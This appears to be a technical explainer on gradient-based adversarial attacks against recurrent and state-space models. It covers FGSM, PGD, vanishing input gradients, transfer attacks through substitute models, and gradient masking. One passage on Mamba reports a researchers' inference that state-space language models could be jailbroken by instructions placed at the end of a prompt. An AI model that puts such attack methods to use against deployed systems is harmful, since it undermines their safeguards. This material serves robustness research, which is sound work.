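# Vanishing gradients in adversarial attacks on recurrent models, and transfer from substitute models

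## What does it mean to attack a recurrent model through its gradients?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input, usually too small to matter to a person, that makes the model produce a wrong output. Many of these attacks use gradients. The attacker computes how changing each part of the input would affect the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then shifts the input in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers developed this technique on image classifiers, which process a whole picture at once. A recurrent model processes a sequence, such as a sound, a sentence, or a log of a program's actions, one step at a time. It passes a running summary of the sequence so far, called its state, from each step to the next. If the model gives its answer at the end, the attacker has to compute the gradient back through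 every step to reach the beginning of the sequence.

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, trained a recurrent network to tell sad speech from angry speech. Each clip lasted six seconds, or 96,000 samples at 16,000 a second, with values between 0 and 1. The network mislabelled 16% of the unaltered clips, 48% with a perturbation of strength 0.015 on that scale, and 51% at strength 0.02, which is about what random guessing between two labels would give. Ten listeners each heard five clips altered at strength 0.02, and they named the emotion correctly every time.

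### The smallest change that alters the output

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In its strict sense it means the input that lies closest to the original and still gets a different output. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a perturbation $\eta$, the attacker has to

$$\text{minimise } \|\eta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta) \neq f(x).$$

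Szegedy and colleagues also required that the result be a valid image and that the network give it a particular wrong label the attacker chose. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 made one small network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, about 50% larger, caused that network no errors. The effect therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change, which an attacker gets from the gradient.

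The term has since been used more loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires only that an adversarial example resemble the original by some measure of distance and change the model's prediction as the attacker wishes. Most attackers now fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and look for the most damaging perturbation within it, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation that works. They usually measure the perturbation by its max norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single entry of the input. A max-norm budget of 0.015 lets the attacker change every one of the 96,000 samples by up to 0.015.

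### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number for each entry of the input. The sign function turns each number into +1 or −1, or 0 if the number is zero.

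Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear in the input, so a perturbation $\eta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient's $i$-th entry. Each $\eta_i$ can be anything between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when every $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which is why FGSM uses the sign of the gradient and not the gradient itself. The size of each gradient entry therefore doesn't affect the step. An entry of one billionth shifts its sample by as much as an entry of one, provided the computer still gets the sign right.

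The linear approximation is exact for a linear model, so the attack is the best possible within its perturbation limit. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that classified digits as 3s or 7s, raising its error from 1.6% to 99% with a perturbation limit of 0.25.

The same linear picture explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. If a unit sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, FGSM shifts its value by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the length of the input while the budget $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. With 96,000 samples and a budget of 0.015, the shift is 1,440 times the average weight. This is an idealisation for the speech network, which first cuts the clip into 40-millisecond frames, so no single unit reads all of it. In the idealised case, if the gradient gives the right direction only for the last tenth of the samples, the attacker can use only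 a tenth of $n$.

FGSM aims at speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, because the straight-line picture holds only nearby. This is projected gradient descent, PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

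$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The index $k$ counts rounds of the attack, not the time steps of a sequence. The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget, which for the max norm means clipping each entry. For example, if a sample starts at 0.500 with a budget of 0.015 and a step moves it to 0.518, the projection moves it back to 0.515.

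Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their networks were all non-recurrent image classifiers, so the experiments don't directly show that the same holds for a recurrent model, whose gradient may shrink before it reaches the input.

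Both methods also assume that the attacker can change the input by arbitrarily small amounts. NIST counts this as an advantage of images, and audio samples share it. Words are discrete, so attacks on text need an extra step to map the result back to real words.

### Unrolling the recurrence

The simplest recurrent model updates its state by

$$s_t = \tanh(W s_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after that step, and $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. The function tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last step, $n$, the model computes its answer from $s_n$.

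In a diagram this layer feeds its output back into itself, and the chain rule cannot work its way through a loop. Unrolling removes the loop by writing out one copy of the layer per time step. For a sequence of three steps:

$$s_3 = \tanh\big(W \tanh(W \tanh(W s_0 + U x_1) + U x_2) + U x_3\big).$$

The unrolled model is an ordinary deep network, except that all its layers share their weights and each layer receives a new piece of input. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule that trains other networks, can therefore be applied to it directly. Researchers had trained recurrent models this way since the late 1980s, well before *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) first applied unrolling to attacks.

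Training and attacking do, however, want different things from the backward pass. Write $e_t$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum inside the tanh at step $t$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t \, s_{t-1}^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = U^{\top} e_t .$$

Training holds the data fixed and uses the weight gradient, $\partial L / \partial W$, to change the weights so that the loss falls, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\partial L / \partial x_t$, to change the input so that the loss rises. The weight gradient is a sum over all time steps, so even if $e_t$ is close to zero at the start of the sequence, contributions from the last few steps can still keep the sum large enough to be useful. Those contributions can't make up for a small gradient at $x_1$, which depends on $e_1$ alone, and $e_1$ contains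 a product of one matrix for every later step. A recurrent model can therefore train reasonably well and still have an input gradient that is close to zero for most of the clip.

Most recurrent models used in practice have gates. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a memory cell in addition to its state. At each step it computes three gates from the new input and the previous state, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, so a value near 1 keeps them and a value near 0 erases them. The input gate scales the new material before the network adds it to the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the state. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell. Its update gate blends the old state with a newly proposed one, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal. Engineers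 adopted gates to keep the gradient from vanishing over long sequences during training, but gates may not preserve the input gradient as well.

Feed-forward sequence models have no loop to unroll. A convolutional network stacks several layers of small learned filters that slide along the sequence. In a transformer, every position can use information from every other position within a single layer. The designer of either network chooses how many layers separate an early input from the output, whereas in a recurrent model that number depends on the length of the sequence.

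Gong and Poellabauer built a recurrent and a convolutional model for their speech tasks. The first sixteen layers have the same design in both models and process each 40-millisecond frame separately. A six-second clip has 150 frames. In the recurrent model, information from the first frame then passes through an LSTM layer 150 times before reaching the single output layer, while information from the last frame passes through the LSTM once. In the convolutional model, every frame goes through the same fourteen further layers.

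### Borrowing another model's gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute all of the gradients above. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST also recognises cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the target's architecture but not its weights.

The classic way around missing gradients is to use a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had the target label a small set of inputs and trained a local network on those labels. They then moved each input in the direction in which the local network's output changed fastest, had the target label the new points too, and retrained. After a few rounds, the local network's class boundaries resembled the target's. They used the local network's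 gradients to craft adversarial examples, which they sent to the target. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them.

Such an example is said to transfer when it fools the target, which can happen even if the two models are of different kinds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to pairs of different kinds of model, including support vector machines and decision trees. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that examples transfer because a perturbation only has to be large enough and point in roughly the same direction as the target's own gradient. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits across six models, the share that fooled a model other than the one they were made for ranged from 2% to 87%.

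The altered speech clips were also cases of transfer. Gong and Poellabauer crafted them on the convolutional network and then tested them on the recurrent one. Unlike a black-box attacker, who builds a substitute because the target's gradient is unavailable, they had the recurrent model's gradient but judged it useless for most of the clip.

How impressive a transfer rate is depends on what counts as success. In an untargeted attack any error will do. A targeted attack must produce one chosen output $t$, and FGSM then steps down the loss for that output, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

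$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image models, but targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label when transferred unless the attacker crafted them on several substitutes at once. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks on image classifiers, still found targeted transfer much harder than untargeted transfer, although methods that tune the substitute had narrowed the gap considerably.

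With only two labels the distinction disappears, because every error produces the other label. Gong and Poellabauer treat 50% as the highest error rate an attack can cause in their sad-or-angry task, but a perfect attack would reach 100%. The attack on the logistic regression for 3s and 7s came within a percentage point of that, though with a far larger perturbation budget and full access to the model. An error rate of 51% means that the recurrent network's answers were no better than guesses, not that the attacker could choose them.

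Three questions remain. Why does the gradient shrink as it propagates back through a recurrent model? Does the shrinking protect the model or only make it look safer than it is? How well can a model with a different architecture serve as a substitute for it?

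## Why do gradients shrink on the way back through recurrent layers?

In the simple recurrent model $s_t = \tanh(W s_{t-1} + U x_t)$ with a loss on the last state, the gradient with respect to an early input is multiplied by one factor for each later step. If most of these factors shrink the gradient even slightly, little of it remains after a hundred steps.

### The product of step Jacobians

The derivative of $\tanh(a)$ is $1-\tanh^2(a)$. The Jacobian of one state with respect to the previous one, meaning the table of all the derivatives between their entries, is therefore

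$$J_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} = \operatorname{diag}(1 - s_t^2)\, W,$$

where $s_t^2$ squares each entry and diag writes the results along the diagonal of a matrix that has zeros elsewhere. The input $x_i$ enters its state through $U$ in place of $W$, so the input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = U^\top \operatorname{diag}(1-s_i^2)\; J_{i+1}^\top J_{i+2}^\top \cdots J_n^\top \; \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}.$$

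Backpropagation evaluates this formula from right to left. It starts with the derivative at the last state and multiplies by one transposed Jacobian for each step back, $n-i$ in all.

The tanh derivative is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the unit's state is exactly 0, so the diagonal matrix can never enlarge the gradient. $W$ can. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and no Jacobian in the product can stretch the gradient by more than that. Hence

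$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le \sigma_{\max}^{\,n-i}\; \|U\| \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}\right\|.$$

If $\sigma_{\max}$ is below 1, the right-hand side falls exponentially with the distance between the input and the end of the sequence.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, studied this product because it also appears in the weight gradient. They showed that if the slope of the non-linearity never exceeds $\gamma$, a largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ below $1/\gamma$ is sufficient for the gradient to vanish. The bound $\gamma$ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, so gradients in a sigmoid network vanish whenever $\sigma_{\max}$ is below 4.

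The bound also shows that, with tanh, the gradient can explode only if $\sigma_{\max}$ is above 1. But a value above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the tanh derivatives may shrink the gradient by more than $W$ stretches it, or the gradient may point in a direction that $W$ doesn't stretch.

It's easy to state these conditions with eigenvalues by mistake. For a linear network, with no tanh at all, eigenvalues are the right quantity: Pascanu and colleagues show that a spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$) below 1 suffices for vanishing and one above 1 is necessary for explosion. In the 2012 preprint, Pascanu and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue for the non-linear case as well, where it can fail. Take

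$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $W$ are 0, and $W^2 = 0$, so a linear network would lose its gradient after two steps. If the inputs hold a tanh network at the state (0, 0.95), the two tanh derivatives are 1 and about 0.1. The step Jacobian then has rows (2, −2) and (0.2, −0.2) and an eigenvalue of 1.8, so the gradient can grow by 80% a step. The largest singular value of $W$ is 4, so the published condition correctly does not guarantee that the gradient will vanish.

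### Six seconds of speech

Suppose a plain tanh layer replaced Gong and Poellabauer's LSTM and read the 150 frames of one of their speech clips. The gradient would be multiplied by 149 step Jacobians and one last tanh derivative on its way back to the first frame, for a total of 150 factors.

To estimate such factors, let $W$ be orthogonal, so that its singular values are all 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. If every unit's state has the same magnitude, each step then multiplies the gradient's length by only the tanh derivative.

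| Factor per step | State size that produces it | Left after 50 steps (2 s) | Left after 150 steps (6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.077 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.0052 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

States range from −1 to 1, so a typical size of 0.32 is not unusual, yet it leaves the first frame with only about a ten-millionth of its gradient. Small differences in the factor also have a large effect. After 150 steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.99 at each step is 1.6 million times larger than one multiplied by 0.9.

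The last entry, $2^{-150}$, is too small to store in 32-bit single precision, whose smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$. A gradient that starts at 1 and halves 150 times therefore becomes exactly zero. The sign function in FGSM then returns zero, and the attack leaves the first frame unchanged. In the other rows, the gradient keeps its sign. Whether a gradient of $10^{-7}$ is a real obstacle to an attacker is a separate question.

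How much the gradient shrinks depends on the number of steps, not the duration of the sound. If the layer read the 96,000 samples one at a time, even a factor of 0.99 per step would shrink the gradient to about $10^{-419}$ of its original size by the first sample. Cutting the clip into frames reduces the number of steps by a factor of 640.

### Networks that remember also lose the gradient

If $\sigma_{\max}$ is below 1 and an attacker changes the first input by $\delta$, the last state moves by at most $\sigma_{\max}^{\,n-1}\|U\|\|\delta\|$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. This bound holds for $\delta$ of any size, so the tiny gradient accurately reflects how little the first input affects the last state.

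Nearly twenty years earlier, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) had found in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that gradients also vanish in networks that retain information. They asked what a network needs to store one bit of information for an arbitrary time despite continuing input noise. Their analysis assumes that the network uses an attractor, a set of states towards which its own dynamics pull nearby states. The attractor is hyperbolic if, at every point in it, all eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobian are below 1 in absolute value. A hyperbolic attractor has a region around it from which the Jacobian over any number of steps also has all eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value. Bengio and colleagues call a network robustly latched while its state is in this region.

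Bengio and colleagues prove that if a network stays robustly latched from time 0 onwards, the derivative of its state at time $t$ with respect to its state at time 0 goes to zero as $t$ grows. Outside the latched region, but still in the attractor's basin, small differences grow exponentially, and a little noise can send the state to the wrong attractor. So a network that stores its bit this way either is sensitive to noise or has a vanishing gradient. The proof covers hyperbolic attractors, and the paper leaves the case of chaotic ones open.

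Their test case was a single neuron that feeds back into itself, $s_t = \tanh(w s_{t-1} + h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the input. If $w$ is above 1, the neuron has one positive and one negative attractor, and the sign of the state stores the bit. For $w = 1.25$, the attractors are at about ±0.71, where the tanh derivative is 0.495, so each step back multiplies the gradient by 1.25 × 0.495, or 0.62. For $w = 2$, the attractors are at ±0.96 and the factor falls to 0.17. The larger weight holds the bit against stronger noise but makes the gradient vanish faster. The largest singular value for a single neuron is $w$, so this case also shows that a value above 1 need not make gradients explode.

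Although the paper is about training, its accompanying experiment resembles an adversarial attack, because it tries to steer a recurrent model by following the input gradient to the start of a sequence. Bengio and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the first few inputs to the neuron so that its output would have the right sign at the end of the sequence. The inputs at all later steps were Gaussian noise. In one version, with three adjustable inputs and 20 steps, gradient descent also adjusted the weight, and it rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight small. In another version, with the initial weight at 1.25, the task came down to tuning the inputs alone, and success became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. These failures don't necessarily carry over to FGSM and PGD, which use only the gradient's sign, whereas plain gradient descent takes steps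 in proportion to the gradient.

Latched and forgetful networks respond differently to larger changes. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a latched network, a change of finite size may push the state into another basin of attraction and produce a very different result, even though the derivative is close to zero. The early part of the sequence may therefore have determined the output even when the gradient with respect to it is almost zero.

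### Forget gates

The LSTM changes what the gradient has to pass through. Its memory cell $c_t$ and state $s_t$ follow

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + q_t \odot z_t, \qquad s_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $f_t$, $q_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, $z_t = \tanh(W_z s_{t-1} + U_z x_t)$ is the new material, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the gates and the new material stay fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is just $f_t$. Along this direct route, from cell to cell,

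$$\left.\frac{\partial c_n}{\partial c_i}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \operatorname{diag}\Big(\prod_{t=i+1}^{n} f_t\Big).$$

This product contains no $W$ and no tanh derivative. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes the LSTM's solution to vanishing gradients as recurrent connections with a fixed weight of one. In that form every factor is 1, so the gradient does not shrink along the direct route over any number of steps.

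A forget gate replaces the fixed weight with a sigmoid, whose value is always below 1. The table for the tanh layer applies again, with the gate value as the factor per step. When the sum inside the gate is 0, the gate value is 0.5, and over 150 frames the direct route multiplies the gradient by a factor too small for single precision to represent. A sum of 1 gives a gate value of 0.73, which leaves about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ of the gradient over the same 150 frames. The sum has to be about 4.6 for the gate value to reach 0.99. Keeping half the gradient over the whole clip requires an average gate value of 0.995.

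The LSTM nevertheless reduces the problem considerably, because each cell has its own forget gate. A cell whose gate stays at 0.999 keeps 86% of its gradient over 150 frames, while another cell can forget within ten. In the tanh layer, $W$ mixes all the units at every step, and it must also offset the tanh derivatives to stop a gradient from shrinking.

Several things still stand between the early input and the loss. One is that the factors multiply, so a single frame with a gate value of 0.01 cuts the gradient for everything before it in that cell by a factor of a hundred, even if the gate is wide open at all the other frames. An LSTM that never closed a forget gate could never clear out what it no longer needed. Another is that the cell path isn't the whole path. Written out from the loss to the input, the direct contribution is

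$$U_z^\top \operatorname{diag}\Big(q_i \odot (1-z_i^2) \odot \prod_{t=i+1}^{n} f_t \,\odot\, o_n \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_n)\big)\Big)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}.$$

If the input gate $q_i$ is nearly shut at frame $i$, that frame's direct contribution is small even when every forget gate is open. The final tanh can also shrink the gradient, though it applies only once rather than at every step. A cell whose forget gates stay open can accumulate a large value, and at $c_n = 3$ the derivative of tanh is only 0.01.

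The gradient also has indirect routes. The input changes the gates at its own step, and each state feeds into the next step's gates and candidate values through further weight matrices. These routes contain the same kind of matrix products as the tanh layer and can shrink or grow in the same ways. Their contributions can add to the direct one or partly cancel it, so the forget-gate product is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the full gradient. It describes only the direct route, which was designed to preserve the gradient over many steps. In a GRU, one minus the update gate plays the same role as the forget gate, under the convention that a larger update gate lets in more of the candidate state.

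How far the gradient falls thus depends on the gate values a network learns, not just on its architecture. Gong and Poellabauer plotted the gradient of a trained speech model, which is more direct evidence than any of these examples.

### The readout sets the length of the path

Everything so far assumes that the loss depends only on the last state, as in the sad-or-angry classifier. Many sequence models combine their states differently, so an early input may have a much shorter path to the loss.

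Mean pooling averages all the states and classifies the average, $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$. The input gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=i}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{s}}.$$

The term with $t=i$ crosses no recurrent step. As an example, we use 150 frames and a factor of 0.9 per step, and assume for simplicity that the contributions all have the same sign. With a loss on the last state, the first frame's gradient is $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and the last frame's is 0.9. With mean pooling, they are 0.06 and 0.006. The first frame now has the larger gradient because it influences all 150 states, while the last frame influences only one. Dividing by 150 shrinks every frame's gradient by the same factor, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only signs.

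A loss at every frame similarly gives each input a short path to the loss at its own step. Pascanu and colleagues write the total loss as a sum of these per-step losses. The gradients of the individual losses can point in different directions, though, so they may cancel. The short path also doesn't help an attacker who wants early sound to change one particular output much later, because the gradient from that output's loss still reaches the early input only through the long chain of steps.

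Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where the model computes the weights $\alpha_t$ from the states and they add up to 1. State $s_i$ affects this average directly, in proportion to $\alpha_i$, and indirectly, by changing its own weight. The derivative of the average with respect to the score behind that weight is $\alpha_i$ times the difference between $s_i$ and the average, so the indirect effect is also proportional to $\alpha_i$. Every frame therefore has a short path, but the path carries very little gradient for frames with almost no weight, whether they come early or late.

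A bidirectional model adds a second recurrent layer that runs from the end of the sequence to the beginning. If the classifier uses the final state of each layer, the first frame is one step from the end of the backward layer and the last frame is one step from the end of the forward layer. The weakest gradient then moves to the middle of the clip, about 75 steps from either end. Roughly $4 \times 10^{-4}$ of the gradient remains there at a factor of 0.9 per step, and about 0.02 at 0.95. If the classifier instead uses both layers' output at the last frame, the backward layer has processed only that frame, so the gradient for the first frame must still pass back through the whole forward layer.

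### State-space models multiply decay factors too

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent models for long sequences. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. In the notation of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, a layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors, $b_t$ encodes the new token, $\Delta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes it into the state, and $c_t$ reads out the answer. The recurrence is linear in the state, so there is no tanh between one step and the next. Unrolling it gives

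$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} A_r\Big)\Delta_s\, b_s(x_s) + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t).$$

The layer multiplies what it wrote at step $s$ by every decay factor between steps $s$ and $t$. This product has the same form as the forget-gate product.

In Mamba, $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where the entries of $A$ are negative, so all the decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1. The model computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token, a mechanism called selection. With $\Delta_t = 0.1$, an entry of −1 in $A$ gives a decay factor of 0.90 and an entry of −10 gives 0.37. A token can therefore influence later outputs both through what it writes and through how much of the older state it lets fade. Wang and colleagues prove that the total influence still decays exponentially:

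$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C\, e^{-\kappa (t-s)}, \qquad \kappa = \log\frac{1}{A_{\max}},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor anywhere in the sequence and $C$ doesn't depend on the distance. They conclude that the layer has an inherent recency bias. *SEMA* reaches the same conclusion about Mamba from the same fact: *SEMA* (2025) derives exponential forgetting from factors that lie between 0 and 1.

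The theorem only gives an upper limit, so it allows a very long memory when $A_{\max}$ is close to 1. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.9999, the exponential term is still 0.90 after 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection could bring $A_{\max}$ closer to 1. Their measurements are stronger evidence of exponential decay. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell linearly with distance, as it would under exponential decay, both before and during training. In Pythia, a family of transformer language models, influence was high at the beginning and end of the text and lower in the middle.

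Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of corrupting early or late tokens. They turned the small colour images of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, into sequences of 1,024 pixels. They trained three-layer models to classify each image using a special token placed after the last pixel. Then they replaced blocks of pixels with Gaussian noise. The table shows classification accuracies, and its H3 and RWKV models belong to the same broad family as Mamba.

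| Pixels replaced | H3 | RWKV | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 47.4% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| First 32 | 65.4% | 46.6% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| 32 in the middle | 60.3% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Last 32 | 56.9% | 15.0% | 12.6% | 53.5% |
| First 256 | 63.9% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 26.3% |
| Last 256 | 39.4% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 24.9% |

Noise in the last row of the image, 32 pixels, lowered Mamba's accuracy to close to the 10% expected from guessing. Noise in the first row lowered it by less than two points. The transformer had the opposite weakness, at least for a single row, so a lack of useful content in the top row can't fully explain why noise there affected Mamba so little. The decay was only partial, since replacing the middle block, almost 500 steps before the end, still lowered Mamba's accuracy by 16 points.

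Wang and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but they replaced pixels outright with random noise, without using gradients or keeping to a small perturbation budget. The experiment shows where a large change does the most damage, which is good evidence of recency bias but only indirect evidence about the input gradient. The readout also matters. Wang and colleagues deliberately put the classification token last, and they say that mean pooling or a token in the middle of the sequence is generally more robust.

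In a second test, Wang and colleagues pasted pixels from images of a chosen class, such as horses, over the beginning or end of other images. The state-space models misclassified the altered image as the chosen class far more often when the pasted pixels came last. Patches covering less than a quarter of the image rarely worked. Wang and colleagues infer that state-space language models may be easy to jailbreak with instructions at the end of a prompt, because the system prompt comes first, but they ran no jailbreak experiment.

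Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and found that depth helped more with longer contexts, but with a context of 2,048 tokens, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become increasingly alike. To fix this, they propose polarisation, which sets one decay factor permanently to 1 and another to 0. The factor of 1 is essentially the LSTM's fixed unit weight. On a task that required recalling values from 256 key-value pairs, the factor of 1 alone raised a two-layer Mamba's accuracy from 36% to 56%. A four-layer model with both changes reached 82%, compared with 34% without them.

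Such results concern when Mamba forgets, but *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that what it forgets, especially in natural text, remained unknown. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied Mamba's related trouble retrieving a fact from a long text, even when the question comes first and the model could in principle ignore everything else. They gave two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a synthetic phone book. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

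Yarden and colleagues traced the difference to the selection gate $\Delta_t$. A high value nearly resets the state to the current token, while a low value preserves the existing state. Copying the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from the run with the marker into the run without it raised accuracy almost to the marked run's level. Scaling up the gates at those ten tokens made retrieval nearly perfect, and scaling them down nearly abolished it. Without the marker, the information that an entry was relevant took nearly ten layers to become readable in the token's representation. It reached the gates several layers after that, often too late for the layers that mattered.

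The intervention targeted only the digits' own gates, and the phone number survived the entries that came after it. A strong enough write could outlast the decay, so the decay itself wasn't what prevented retrieval in that task. In the unrolled formula, $\Delta_s$ stands outside the product of decay factors, much as the LSTM's input gate stands outside the product of forget gates. Yarden and colleagues measured retrieval, not input gradients, but the formula suggests that two tokens equally far from the end can have very different gradients, depending on how strongly the model wrote each into its state.

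## When does a small gradient stop an attack?

Gong and Poellabauer found that even with LSTM layers, the gradient of their recurrent speech model was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples of a clip. They concluded that gradient-based attacks would fail. But FGSM and the max-norm version of PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken these attacks as long as its sign is right.

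An experiment on a non-recurrent image classifier partly supports this objection. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, examined a proposed defence that pushes a network's hidden units close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The non-zero gradient entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, and Brendel and Bethge suspected that some were rounding errors. FGSM still succeeded on 62% of the images whose gradients had any non-zero entries.

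But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM changed nothing. The network kept an accuracy of 96.6% under attack, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. Brendel and Bethge then made a copy of the network with slightly less steep sigmoids and used its gradient to attack the original network. Accuracy fell to 1.7%.

### Where size matters

A small gradient most clearly stops a sign-based attack when it rounds to zero, but rounding can also corrupt the sign. A single-precision number normally keeps about seven significant digits whatever its size, so multiplying many small factors loses little accuracy until the result nears the bottom of the format's range. Adding numbers that nearly cancel can produce a much larger relative error. If two routes through an LSTM contribute about +0.3 and −0.3 to an input's gradient and their true sum is $10^{-9}$, rounding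 errors of around $10^{-8}$ can determine the sign. Double precision, with about sixteen digits and a far wider range, fixes many of these cases but slows the attack.

Size also matters when positions share a budget. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the usual step spends it in proportion to the gradient $g$:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If each of 150 frames is a single number and the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 at each step back in time, the last ten frames take 88% of the squared budget and the first frame moves by only about $7 \times 10^{-8}\,\varepsilon$. This allocation is the best one if the model is roughly linear within the budget, but a poor one if a larger change to the first frame would have had a disproportionate effect.

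Some attacks use gradient size to choose a few positions to change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses pixels this way, and an attack on text can choose words similarly. In a recurrent model, this method favours positions near the end of the sequence. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) found that on brain-scan series, saliency maps for standard recurrent models highlighted important regions only in the last few time steps. A word-swapping attack with the same bias might never change a word in the opening sentence.

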